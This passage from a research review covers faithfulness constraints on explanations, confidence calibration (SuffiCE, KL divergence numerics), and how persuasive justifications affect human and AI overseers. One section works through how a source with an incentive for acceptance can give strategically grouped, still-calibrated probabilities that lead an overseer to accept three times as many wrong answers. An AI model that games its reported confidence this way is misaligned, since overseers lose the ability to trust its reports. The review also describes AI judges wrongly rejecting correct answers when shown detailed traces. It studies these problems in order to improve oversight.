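The relaxed problem is also weaker than the original because it uses the same λ for every text, which limits the average divergence rather than the divergence of each explanation. With a margin of 0.2, the list of favourable findings could still pass with a divergence of 0.33 if the other explanations matched exactly.

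*VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) applies the same constraint to patches of an image. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) reverses the problem by fixing the number of components and minimising the change in output. *Hide&Seek* (2026) minimises the sum of the KL divergence and a penalty for the number of features, without a fixed tolerance.

A length penalty can favor a shorter explanation over one that matches better. If each finding adds 0.05, fever alone totals 0.11 (0.06 for its divergence and 0.05 for its length). The exact match has three findings and totals 0.15, so it ranks below fever alone, even though fever alone overshoots the model's original confidence by 14 points.

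### Training a model to match its teacher

Researchers can also build matching into the training of the model itself. Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, did this with a teacher model that reads the full text and a student model that sees only the words the teacher has highlighted. The teacher supplies a label, and the student's sufficiency loss is

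−log p(teacher's label | highlighted words)

This looks like an ordinary reward for confidence, but the formula draws the label at random from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher is 69% confident in flu, the label is "flu" 69% of the time and "not flu" the other 31%. For a student with confidence E in flu, the average loss is

−0.69 log E − 0.31 log(1 − E)

The loss is lowest, at 0.62, when E is also 69%, and it rises to 0.95 when E is 95%. If the teacher always passed on its most likely label instead, the loss would be −log E, and a student at 95% would again have a lower loss than one at 69%.

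The loss changes the student but not the highlight. A student that often sees lists of favourable findings could learn that many such lists come from mixed cases, and so answer 69%. That would match the model's original confidence, but a person reading the same list would still see only the favourable evidence.

With 100 labelled examples per class, the full method averaged an F1 score of 66 on five ERASER datasets. A standard BERT model scored 61, or 62 when it also learned from highlights. The method combines several losses, so this gain is weak evidence that matching itself helps.

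### How a match can hide a conflict

The fever, the relative with flu and the negative test have weights of +1.6, +0.4 and −1.2. These sum to 0.8, the same total as all five findings, so they reproduce the 69% exactly. They also show the reader that there is serious evidence against flu.

With a tolerance of five points, however, the smallest acceptable explanation is the muscle aches alone, whose weight of +0.9 gives 71%. A reader would conclude that one modest piece of evidence supported the model's answer and nothing counted against it. In fact, the weights in favour of flu totalled 2.9 and those against it totalled 2.1. A tolerance of two points would exclude the aches, but only because of these particular numbers. If the aches had weighed +0.8 and the gradual onset −0.8, the total would still have been 0.8, and the aches alone would have matched it exactly.

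De Cao and colleagues found the same problem in a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search for the smallest input that preserves the model's answer always kept just one digit, such as a single 8. Yet the model was right more than 99% of the time, which requires counting both digits. They call this problem *hindsight bias*. Because the search starts with the model's answer, it can discard tokens that the model needed to reach that answer.

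DiffMask avoids this by restricting the information used to choose the mask. A small added network chooses which tokens to hide based on the model's internal state at a given layer. It hides nothing until the model has compared the digits with the question, because the internal state doesn't yet contain information about which digits matter. After the comparison, it hides everything except the 8s and 1s. When De Cao and colleagues instead optimised the mask separately for each example in a question-answering task, the misleading explanations returned, so the constraint was not enough without the restriction.

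A simpler safeguard would be to require the explanation to include the strongest evidence against the model's answer, meaning the item whose removal raises the model's confidence most. In the flu example, this is the negative test. The smallest explanation that includes it and stays within five points of the model's original confidence is the combination of fever, relative and test, which matches that confidence exactly.

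This rule still leaves out the gradual onset, whose weight cancels that of the aches. It also works poorly when the contrary evidence is spread across many weak findings. If ten findings each lower the log-odds by 0.3, showing one of them conveys little of their combined effect. And if findings interact, removing them one at a time may not identify the most important one.

### Whether confidence responds to missing evidence

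A match means little if almost any fragment would have produced one. A model that reports 90% confidence whatever it sees will match its original confidence on every explanation, including an empty one. A match can show that an explanation contains the important evidence only if the model's confidence falls when that evidence is missing.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first saw up to 18 frames from each video and then only 6. Removing about two-thirds of the frames changed its confidence by less than 6%. Its average stated confidence fell from 83.2% to 80.4%, and the average probability it gave its chosen option rose from 87.0% to 87.6%.

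Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much it can see. The result supports that conclusion less than it appears to, because confidence should fall with accuracy, not with the number of frames. The error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so six frames were usually enough. Stated confidence fell by about three points, while accuracy fell by about four.

A second test is more convincing. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability it gave its chosen option fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. With only the second half, accuracy was 78.7% and the average probability did not fall. Chance may explain some of these differences, since there were only 300 questions.

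### SuffiCE

In October 2026, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, introduced a method for training this response. They call a question together with whatever evidence the model currently has an *evidence state*. Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to estimate how likely it is to answer correctly from a given state. They set two requirements:

- Among all states with confidence c, the model should succeed with average probability c.
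- When the evidence changes, confidence should change by the same amount as the chance of success.

Calibration alone does not guarantee that the second requirement is met. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time without a key document and 90% of the time with it. A confidence of 50% in both cases would be calibrated on average but would not show that the document was missing.

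SuffiCE works in three steps:

1. Researchers build several evidence states for each problem by showing different parts of its evidence.
2. The model answers ten times from each state, and the share of correct answers becomes the target for that state.
3. A prompt asks the model whether to answer now or seek more information. Training adjusts the probability of "answer" to match the target.

Li and colleagues tested three Qwen models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6. The questions came from emergency admissions for abdominal disease, medical licensing exams, and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts from Wikipedia. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and the observed success rate. SuffiCE reduced this error by 20% to 60% compared with the same models before training. It also beat a standard recalibration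 method on every measure, but by only 5% to 28% on the Brier score.

The clearest result comes from MuSiQue questions in which each fact is needed to look up the next. Given two of the three necessary documents, one model succeeded only 6% of the time, but its confidence averaged 71% before training. SuffiCE lowered that to 16%. A model trained only on complete evidence also learned which questions were hard, but it did worse than the SuffiCE model on every measure and dataset.

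An exam question about a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder, shows why an explanation should match the model's original confidence. The right diagnosis depends on a biopsy.

| Evidence shown | Correct answers | Confidence before training | Confidence after SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and physical examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
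| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model's confidence given the history alone is within five points of its confidence given the full evidence, so the smallest matching explanation would leave out the biopsy. After training, its confidence matches only when it has the history, X-ray and biopsy. Without the biopsy, confidence is still too high, but it is low enough to show that something important is missing.

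SuffiCE compares confidence with the truth in every state, rather than with the model's original confidence. It also estimates the chance of giving any correct answer, not the probability of one particular answer. The MuSiQue results concern missing support. The unhelpful documents in those states were irrelevant, so the experiment does not show whether confidence falls when a document contradicts the answer.

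Calibration across prepared states may also fail for explanations that a search has selected, because a search for high confidence will tend to find fragments on which the model is unusually overconfident. Li and colleagues used test sets of only 60 to 80 problems each and did not test the method on evidence that the model gathered for itself.

### Matching an overconfident model

A matching explanation reproduces any overconfidence in the original model, and a student trained to match an overconfident teacher learns to be overconfident too.

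Researchers can recalibrate the model first. If the full input and the explanation give exactly the same probabilities, applying the same correction to both keeps them equal. However, a correction fitted to complete inputs may not suit fragments, as the SuffiCE result for training on complete evidence suggests.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, proposes a constraint that looks similar to matching:

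calibration error after training ≤ calibration error before training + δ

Sahoo is concerned with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Training a model to win approval might also inflate its confidence, and the constraint would limit this. But the constraint limits calibration error, not the gap between F and E, so a model could satisfy it and still produce explanations that overshoot its original confidence.

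Sahoo left testing the constraint to future work. The experiment behind the proposal was inconclusive. After Sahoo trained an 8-billion-parameter model to agree with planted wrong answers, its calibration error rose from 9.7 to 10.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The paper also suggests penalising the absolute difference between the model's confidence in an answer and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. This would encourage overconfidence. If a model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty at confidence p is

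0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p

The penalty is lowest at 100% confidence, while the squared difference that CALIBER uses is lowest at 60%. The absolute gap between F and E does not have this problem because F is a fixed number, not an outcome that varies from answer to answer.

### Where KL divergence becomes unreliable

KL divergence is hard to interpret when a model is nearly certain. In the flu example, omitting contrary evidence worth 2.1 in log-odds produces a divergence of 0.33. If the model's confidence on the full evidence were 98.2%, the same omission would raise it to 99.8% and produce a divergence of 0.022. The omission can therefore fail a given tolerance in the first case and pass it in the second. A tolerance stated in log-odds would give the same result in both cases.

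Divergence can also grow when confidence hardly changes. Suppose a model is 99% confident with the full input and 99.99999% confident with only the explanation. The divergence is then about 0.11. If confidence with only the explanation rises to 99.9999999999%, the divergence doubles to 0.22, although the overshoot is still about one percentage point.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* reports this kind of instability in a model trained to repair code. The paper measures the KL divergence between the model's answers with the whole prompt and its answers with only the chain of thought. The divergence rose and fell sharply as the certainty of the original answers changed, so a high value did not reliably mean that the chain had left something out. A measure based on gradients varied more smoothly. The paper uses this as its main measure and reserves KL divergence for models whose internals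 are not available.

Another problem is that the divergence is hard to calculate accurately when the two distributions are almost identical, which is the goal of matching. If they differ by a small amount d, the divergence is roughly d². Software usually calculates this tiny number by adding and subtracting much larger ones, and their rounding errors can be larger than the divergence.

In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use. They tested single-variable distributions at standard 32-bit precision. When the true divergence was about 10⁻⁷, 86% of the results were off by at least 1%. For much smaller divergences, about three in ten results were negative, although a true divergence can't be. Users often replace negative results with zero, but this hides the error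 without correcting it and leaves the many wrong results that are positive unchanged.

In the flu example, a five-point tolerance corresponds to a divergence of about 0.006, and these errors are too small to affect it. They matter more in circuit research, where most connections have tiny effects. In three GPT-2 tests, Yang and colleagues found that between 19% and 59% of the connections' scores were negative or off by more than 10%. The largest scores kept nearly the same order at 32-bit precision, so the errors mainly affect which minor connections pass a threshold. But at 16-bit precision, only 38% of the connections ranked in GPT-2 Medium's top 1,000 belonged in the top 1,000.

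Rounding can also disrupt training meant to make one model match another. Yang and colleagues started a student as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it only to minimise the KL divergence between them, so the student should not have changed. In the worst setting, with 16-bit precision, a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens and a high learning rate, the student's top answer differed from its teacher's 97% of the time. When they calculated the divergence directly from the models' logits, without first converting them to rounded probabilities, the student stayed identical to its teacher in all 720 runs.

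## What persuasive justifications do to the people and AI systems that check answers

A matching constraint compares an explanation with the model it explains, but an overseer decides whether to accept the answer and may react to the same explanation quite differently. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses *utility* to mean whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, such as making an accurate decision, and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. Researchers can test utility by giving overseers the same kind of answers with and without a justification.

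### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave 27 master's students visual puzzles. Each was a grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the students chose from eight options. They answered first without help, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a heatmap or a few lines of reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model.

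| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but did not raise their confidence. Reading the explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy or helping them catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they were right about 34% of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

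The increase in confidence was statistically significant but small, at a fifth of a point. Every student saw the explanation last, so some of the increase may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time. A group that reconsidered without an explanation would have shown how much. Because a rating of 3.81 is not a probability, we can't tell from these figures how overconfident the students were.

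### Logic questions on which explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. They divided 80 students into four groups and gave each student ten questions. The AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six of them correctly.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
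|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made the answers more persuasive, students would have corrected fewer mistakes. Even with the explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

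A comparable experiment with 100 students and the visual puzzles showed no such benefit. Students who read the AI's reasoning corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities, although the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.055). Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a grid of shapes. This is plausible, but the two tasks also used different AI models, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

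### Readers who know they have heard one side

People can overrate one-sided evidence even when they know it is one-sided. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students short summaries of six legal disputes. Some students also read the plaintiff's arguments, some the defendant's, and some both. Everyone then predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides would favour the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number.

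| Arguments read | Average prediction | Average width of range | Average error (share of jurors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 10.5 | 0.22 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 10.3 | 0.18 |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.1 | 0.18 |

Students who read only one side's arguments leaned towards that side and were more confident than students who read both, as shown by their narrower ranges. They should have been less confident, because they also had to guess what the other side would argue. They were no more accurate than the students who read both sides, and those who read only the plaintiff's arguments were less accurate.

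The instructions repeatedly told students that the jurors had seen more than the students had. The arguments added no facts to the background summary, so students could have worked out much of the opposing case themselves. This is good evidence that a label such as "these are only the reasons in favour" will not fully correct an overshoot.

The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. The flu diagnosis at 69% is that kind of case because there were substantial findings on both sides.

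### Quotations, agreement and access to evidence

Readers may also judge an explanation by features that have little to do with whether the answer is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied experienced trivia players who worked in teams with AI systems. Each team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Seeing the AI answers raised the teams' accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%.

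Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI explanations. The features that best predicted a correct AI answer included an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Players' choices depended more on surface features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. One feature, grounding in specific evidence, predicted both correctness and players' choices. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that adding a quotation would change a player's mind.

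The AI systems' confidence scores were little help when the systems disagreed with each other or with the players. Different developers had built the systems, and a score of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. In one case, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered "carbon" with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. The team kept its own answer, which was also nitrogen.

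Agreement from an AI system could also mislead the players. When a team's first answer was wrong, and one AI system agreed with it while the other gave the correct answer, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

Readers can also judge an answer by its evidence when that evidence is easy to access. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and either use each verdict or call for more research. Participants saw the system's certainty and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which could include a conflict between the documents.

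Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful source, whichever explanation they saw and whether or not the AI was right. But people who had an explanation used the documents less often, and went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents. A convincing explanation may therefore discourage people from opening the document that contains the caveat.

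Warren and colleagues deliberately made the documents easy to open. They cite an earlier study that provided links to outside sources, which participants followed only 22% to 28% of the time.

### Models are more confident in answers presented as their own

An AI system that checks answers may be judging its own work, and this alone can raise its confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models a multiple-choice question with one of the four options given as the answer, either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. They then asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct, and repeated this for all four options.

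The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | +15.8 | +7.6 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +11.2 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +22.2 |

The answers were identical in both versions and came without any reasoning, so a persuasive explanation did not cause this increase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats anything it wrote as well founded. A small part of the effect might come from the wording, since the prompt used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

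Moving the answer to the user's message also improved calibration without retraining, but the models remained overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the open models' totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as their own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

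The increase depended little on whether the answer was right. Changing the framing can therefore bring average confidence closer to accuracy without making the model much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Detailed accounts of checking can lead AI judges to reject more

A justification can also make an overseer more suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. In one task, a user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The evidence was customer reviews, including a complaint about an $80 meal for two at one candidate. The recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed exactly one.

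The researchers varied the trace, an account of how the assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation. They wrote the traces from templates instead of using real chains of thought. In the most elaborate trace, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the evidence for a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed. The table shows the results when the reviews did not identify the restaurant.

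| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% |
| Check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| The same, with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The overseers caught nearly every mistake despite false claims of checking, but more detailed traces led them to reject more of the correct recommendations.

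Chen and colleagues analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell bad work from good from the tendency to reject:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of wrong recommendations the overseer rejects, and FA is the share of right ones it rejects. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means the overseer is better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and a lower c means it rejects more readily. From the condition with no trace to the one with a check of each requirement, d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.66 and c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The overseers demanded more proof before accepting anything, and were no less able to recognise mistakes.

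The effect varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of right recommendations when it was shown no trace and 96% when it was shown the most elaborate one. Two Claude Opus models barely changed. Qwen was about 94% confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation, almost the same as when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence could not be used to spot the wrong rejections.

In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated this reason and greatly reduced wrongful rejections. But the three susceptible models still rejected more correct recommendations as the traces grew more detailed, often because no review confirmed that a restaurant met a requirement.

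In this experiment, the review that exposed each mistake was always on screen. An overseer is much less able to catch a mistake when the explanation leaves out the counter-evidence, and the experiment does not show whether a detailed trace would increase acceptance in that case.

### Explanations that add causes the data don't support

An explanation can overstate the case by adding claims as well as by leaving out evidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, examined 14,922 explanations that three small language models wrote about unusual days in students' lives. The models saw records of sleep, activity and mood, and sometimes phone use, location or academic deadlines. In a typical failure, a model correctly described a fall in activity but then attributed it to stress, though nothing in the data showed stress.

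Zhu and colleagues call this *epistemic overreach*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation, such as whether it named an unsupported cause or treated missing data as normal behaviour. An explanation's score is its share of "yes" answers. Ordinary requests for an explanation produced average scores of 0.139 to 0.168 across three datasets, or between two and three problems per explanation. Unsupported causes were the most common problem, followed by excessive confidence.

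More data did not reliably help. In one dataset, the average score was 0.170 with basic records and 0.168 with the fullest ones. Extra context can provide material for a plausible story without showing that it is true.

Instructions to stay within the evidence and acknowledge gaps lowered the average scores by 37% to 42%. The improvement was about 60% for GPT-5-nano but much smaller for Qwen-2.5-7B. Cautious wording was not enough to fix an explanation, because "This may reflect stress" still suggests a cause even if the data contain no sign of stress.

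These scores depend heavily on Claude's judgement. Two of the researchers also rated 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach, so what counts as overreach is partly a matter of opinion. The study shows that explanations often claim too much, but it doesn't show how far they raise anyone's confidence above the model's, because it didn't measure the models' own confidence or readers' reactions.

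### How a small error budget changes decisions

An overseer may see only a probability and trust it because the source is known to be well calibrated. A source that has an incentive to get its answers accepted can still exploit that trust. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) analyses this situation mathematically.

In their model, a sender knows the true chance of some outcome and reports a probability p. A reader takes p at face value and chooses the best action for it. The sender's calibration error is

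error = average of |κ(p) − p|

where κ(p) is how often the outcome occurs when the sender reports p. The sender may report anything as long as this error stays within a budget.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and accurately estimates its chance of being right on each. The chance is 95% for 400 of them, 80% for 300 and 60% for the other 300. An overseer accepts any answer that the model reports as at least 90% likely to be right. That threshold makes sense if accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

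To get as many acceptances as possible, the sender's best strategy is to report exactly 90% for the 400 strong answers and for as many weaker ones as the budget allows. Each strong answer is 5 points better than reported, which offsets weaker answers that are worse than reported.

| Calibration error allowed | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overseer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, with honest reports | 400 | 20 | +200 |
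| 0, with strategic reports | 600 | 60 | 0 |
| 1 point | 700 | 80 | −100 |
| 4 points | 800 | 120 | −400 |
| 10 points | 1,000 | 200 | −1,000 |

In the second row, the sender groups 200 of the 80% answers with the 400 strong ones. Exactly 90% of the group is right, so the report is perfectly calibrated, yet the overseer accepts three times as many wrong answers as with honest reports. With an allowance of one point, the sender can also include the remaining 80% answers, and with a larger one it can start adding the 60% answers.

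Feng and Tang prove a more general result for senders whose payoff depends only on the reported probability. Such a sender always has a best strategy that overstates high probabilities, understates low ones, and reports those in between accurately. When the reader only accepts or rejects and the sender always wants acceptance, the sender doesn't need to understate low probabilities. Feng and Tang also construct a case in which a larger error budget benefits the reader, so a larger budget doesn't always cause losses like those in the earlier example.

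The model covers only reported probabilities, but an explanation could have the same effect if it leads a reader to put the chance that an answer is correct at 90% when the AI's confidence is 80%. A calibration check on many such cases might find nothing wrong. Comparing the two figures for each answer would reveal the 10-point gap, if the auditor can see the AI's original confidence.

### Why readers can differ from a model whose explanation matches

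A matched explanation reproduces the confidence of the model that reads it, but another reader may interpret the same evidence differently. In the flu example, the log-odds weights of the fever (+1.6), the relative with flu (+0.4) and the negative test (−1.2) together match the model's original confidence of 69%.

Suppose a doctor believes that the rapid test misses many infections and gives the negative result a weight of only −0.4. The total is then 1.6, which gives a confidence of 83%. Another doctor agrees with the model about all three weights but works in a clinic where only 10% of such patients have flu. Starting from 10% instead of 50% lowers the total to about −1.4, which gives a confidence of 20%. Both doctors have read an explanation that matches perfectly, and neither has reasoned incorrectly.

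Readers also differ in what they assume about evidence they can't see, as the earlier example with five signals showed. Quotations or a fluent style may change their confidence even if the facts stay the same. And a model may react oddly to a fragment that a person reads without difficulty, so a match may depend on a quirk the person doesn't share.

To learn how an explanation affects readers, researchers would have to ask them for a probability and compare it with the model's full-context confidence. They should also compare both with the truth, because a doctor who disagrees with the model may be right. Ratings from 1 to 5, like those in the puzzle experiment, don't allow either comparison.

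### Recommendations for oversight

These findings suggest several changes to how people and AI systems check answers. The table shows which ones the studies in this section tested.

| Change | Tested with people? | Tested with AI judges? |
|---|---|---|
| Record the model's confidence before it writes an explanation | No | No |
| Show confidence with the full input and with the explanation alone | No, only ordinary answer probabilities | No |
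| Supply contrary evidence | Yes, in legal disputes | No, it was present in every condition |
| Reward judges for accuracy | No, everyone received the same kind of reward | No |
| Withhold detailed accounts of checking | No | Yes, fewer wrongful rejections |
| Label evidence with the option it describes | No | Yes, fewer wrongful rejections |
| Present a model's answer as someone else's | No | Yes, better calibration |

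Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, proposed that people become overconfident partly because they focus on supporting evidence when they try to justify an answer they have chosen. Confidence recorded before the justification can't reflect that effect, so it is worth recording early. For a chain of thought, this means recording confidence both before and after the reasoning. Overseers can also write down their own answers first. Cohen and colleagues and Gor and colleagues had participants do this, but only to measure changes, not to test whether it improves decisions.

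One option is to show both figures. A doctor who sees "69% with all findings, 95% with these three" knows that the missing findings count against flu. Showing only the 69% could make matters worse if the doctor treats the list as additional evidence and adds its weight of 2.9 to the 0.8 already behind the 69%, which gives a confidence of 98%. Showing 95% beside the 69% should make the omission easier to notice, but some readers may remember only the higher number. The experiments with ordinary probabilities give limited grounds for optimism. The probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy on either the puzzles or the logic questions, and on the logic questions the model was often very confident in wrong answers.

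Explanations should include contrary evidence. Brenner and colleagues found that asking people to rate the relative strength of the opposing side greatly reduced the bias from one-sided arguments. But the contrary evidence needs to be strong. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that hearing a weak case for one side of a dispute often made people more confident in the other side. An explanation that mentions only the patient's gradual onset of symptoms as evidence against flu could therefore be more misleading than one that mentions the negative test. If a model has no serious counter-evidence, it should say so instead of adding a token objection.

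It is better to reward judges for accuracy than only for catching mistakes, because a judge can catch every mistake by rejecting every answer. In the restaurant experiment, rewarding only caught mistakes would have slightly favoured the detailed traces, even though overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. But accuracy is a poor reward when mistakes are rare. If 95% of answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them is 95% accurate and catches no mistakes.

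The reward should therefore penalize each kind of error according to how much harm it does. Suppose the penalty is nine points for accepting a wrong answer and one point for rejecting a right one. If 95 of 100 answers are right, accepting everything gives a total penalty of 45. At the error rates from the restaurant experiment, the total would be about 38 for judging without a trace and 57 for checking each requirement. When a judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, the squared penalty that CALIBER uses is a suitable choice. The test cases should include wrong answers with persuasive explanations, because a judge that never sees any isn't rewarded for learning to resist them.
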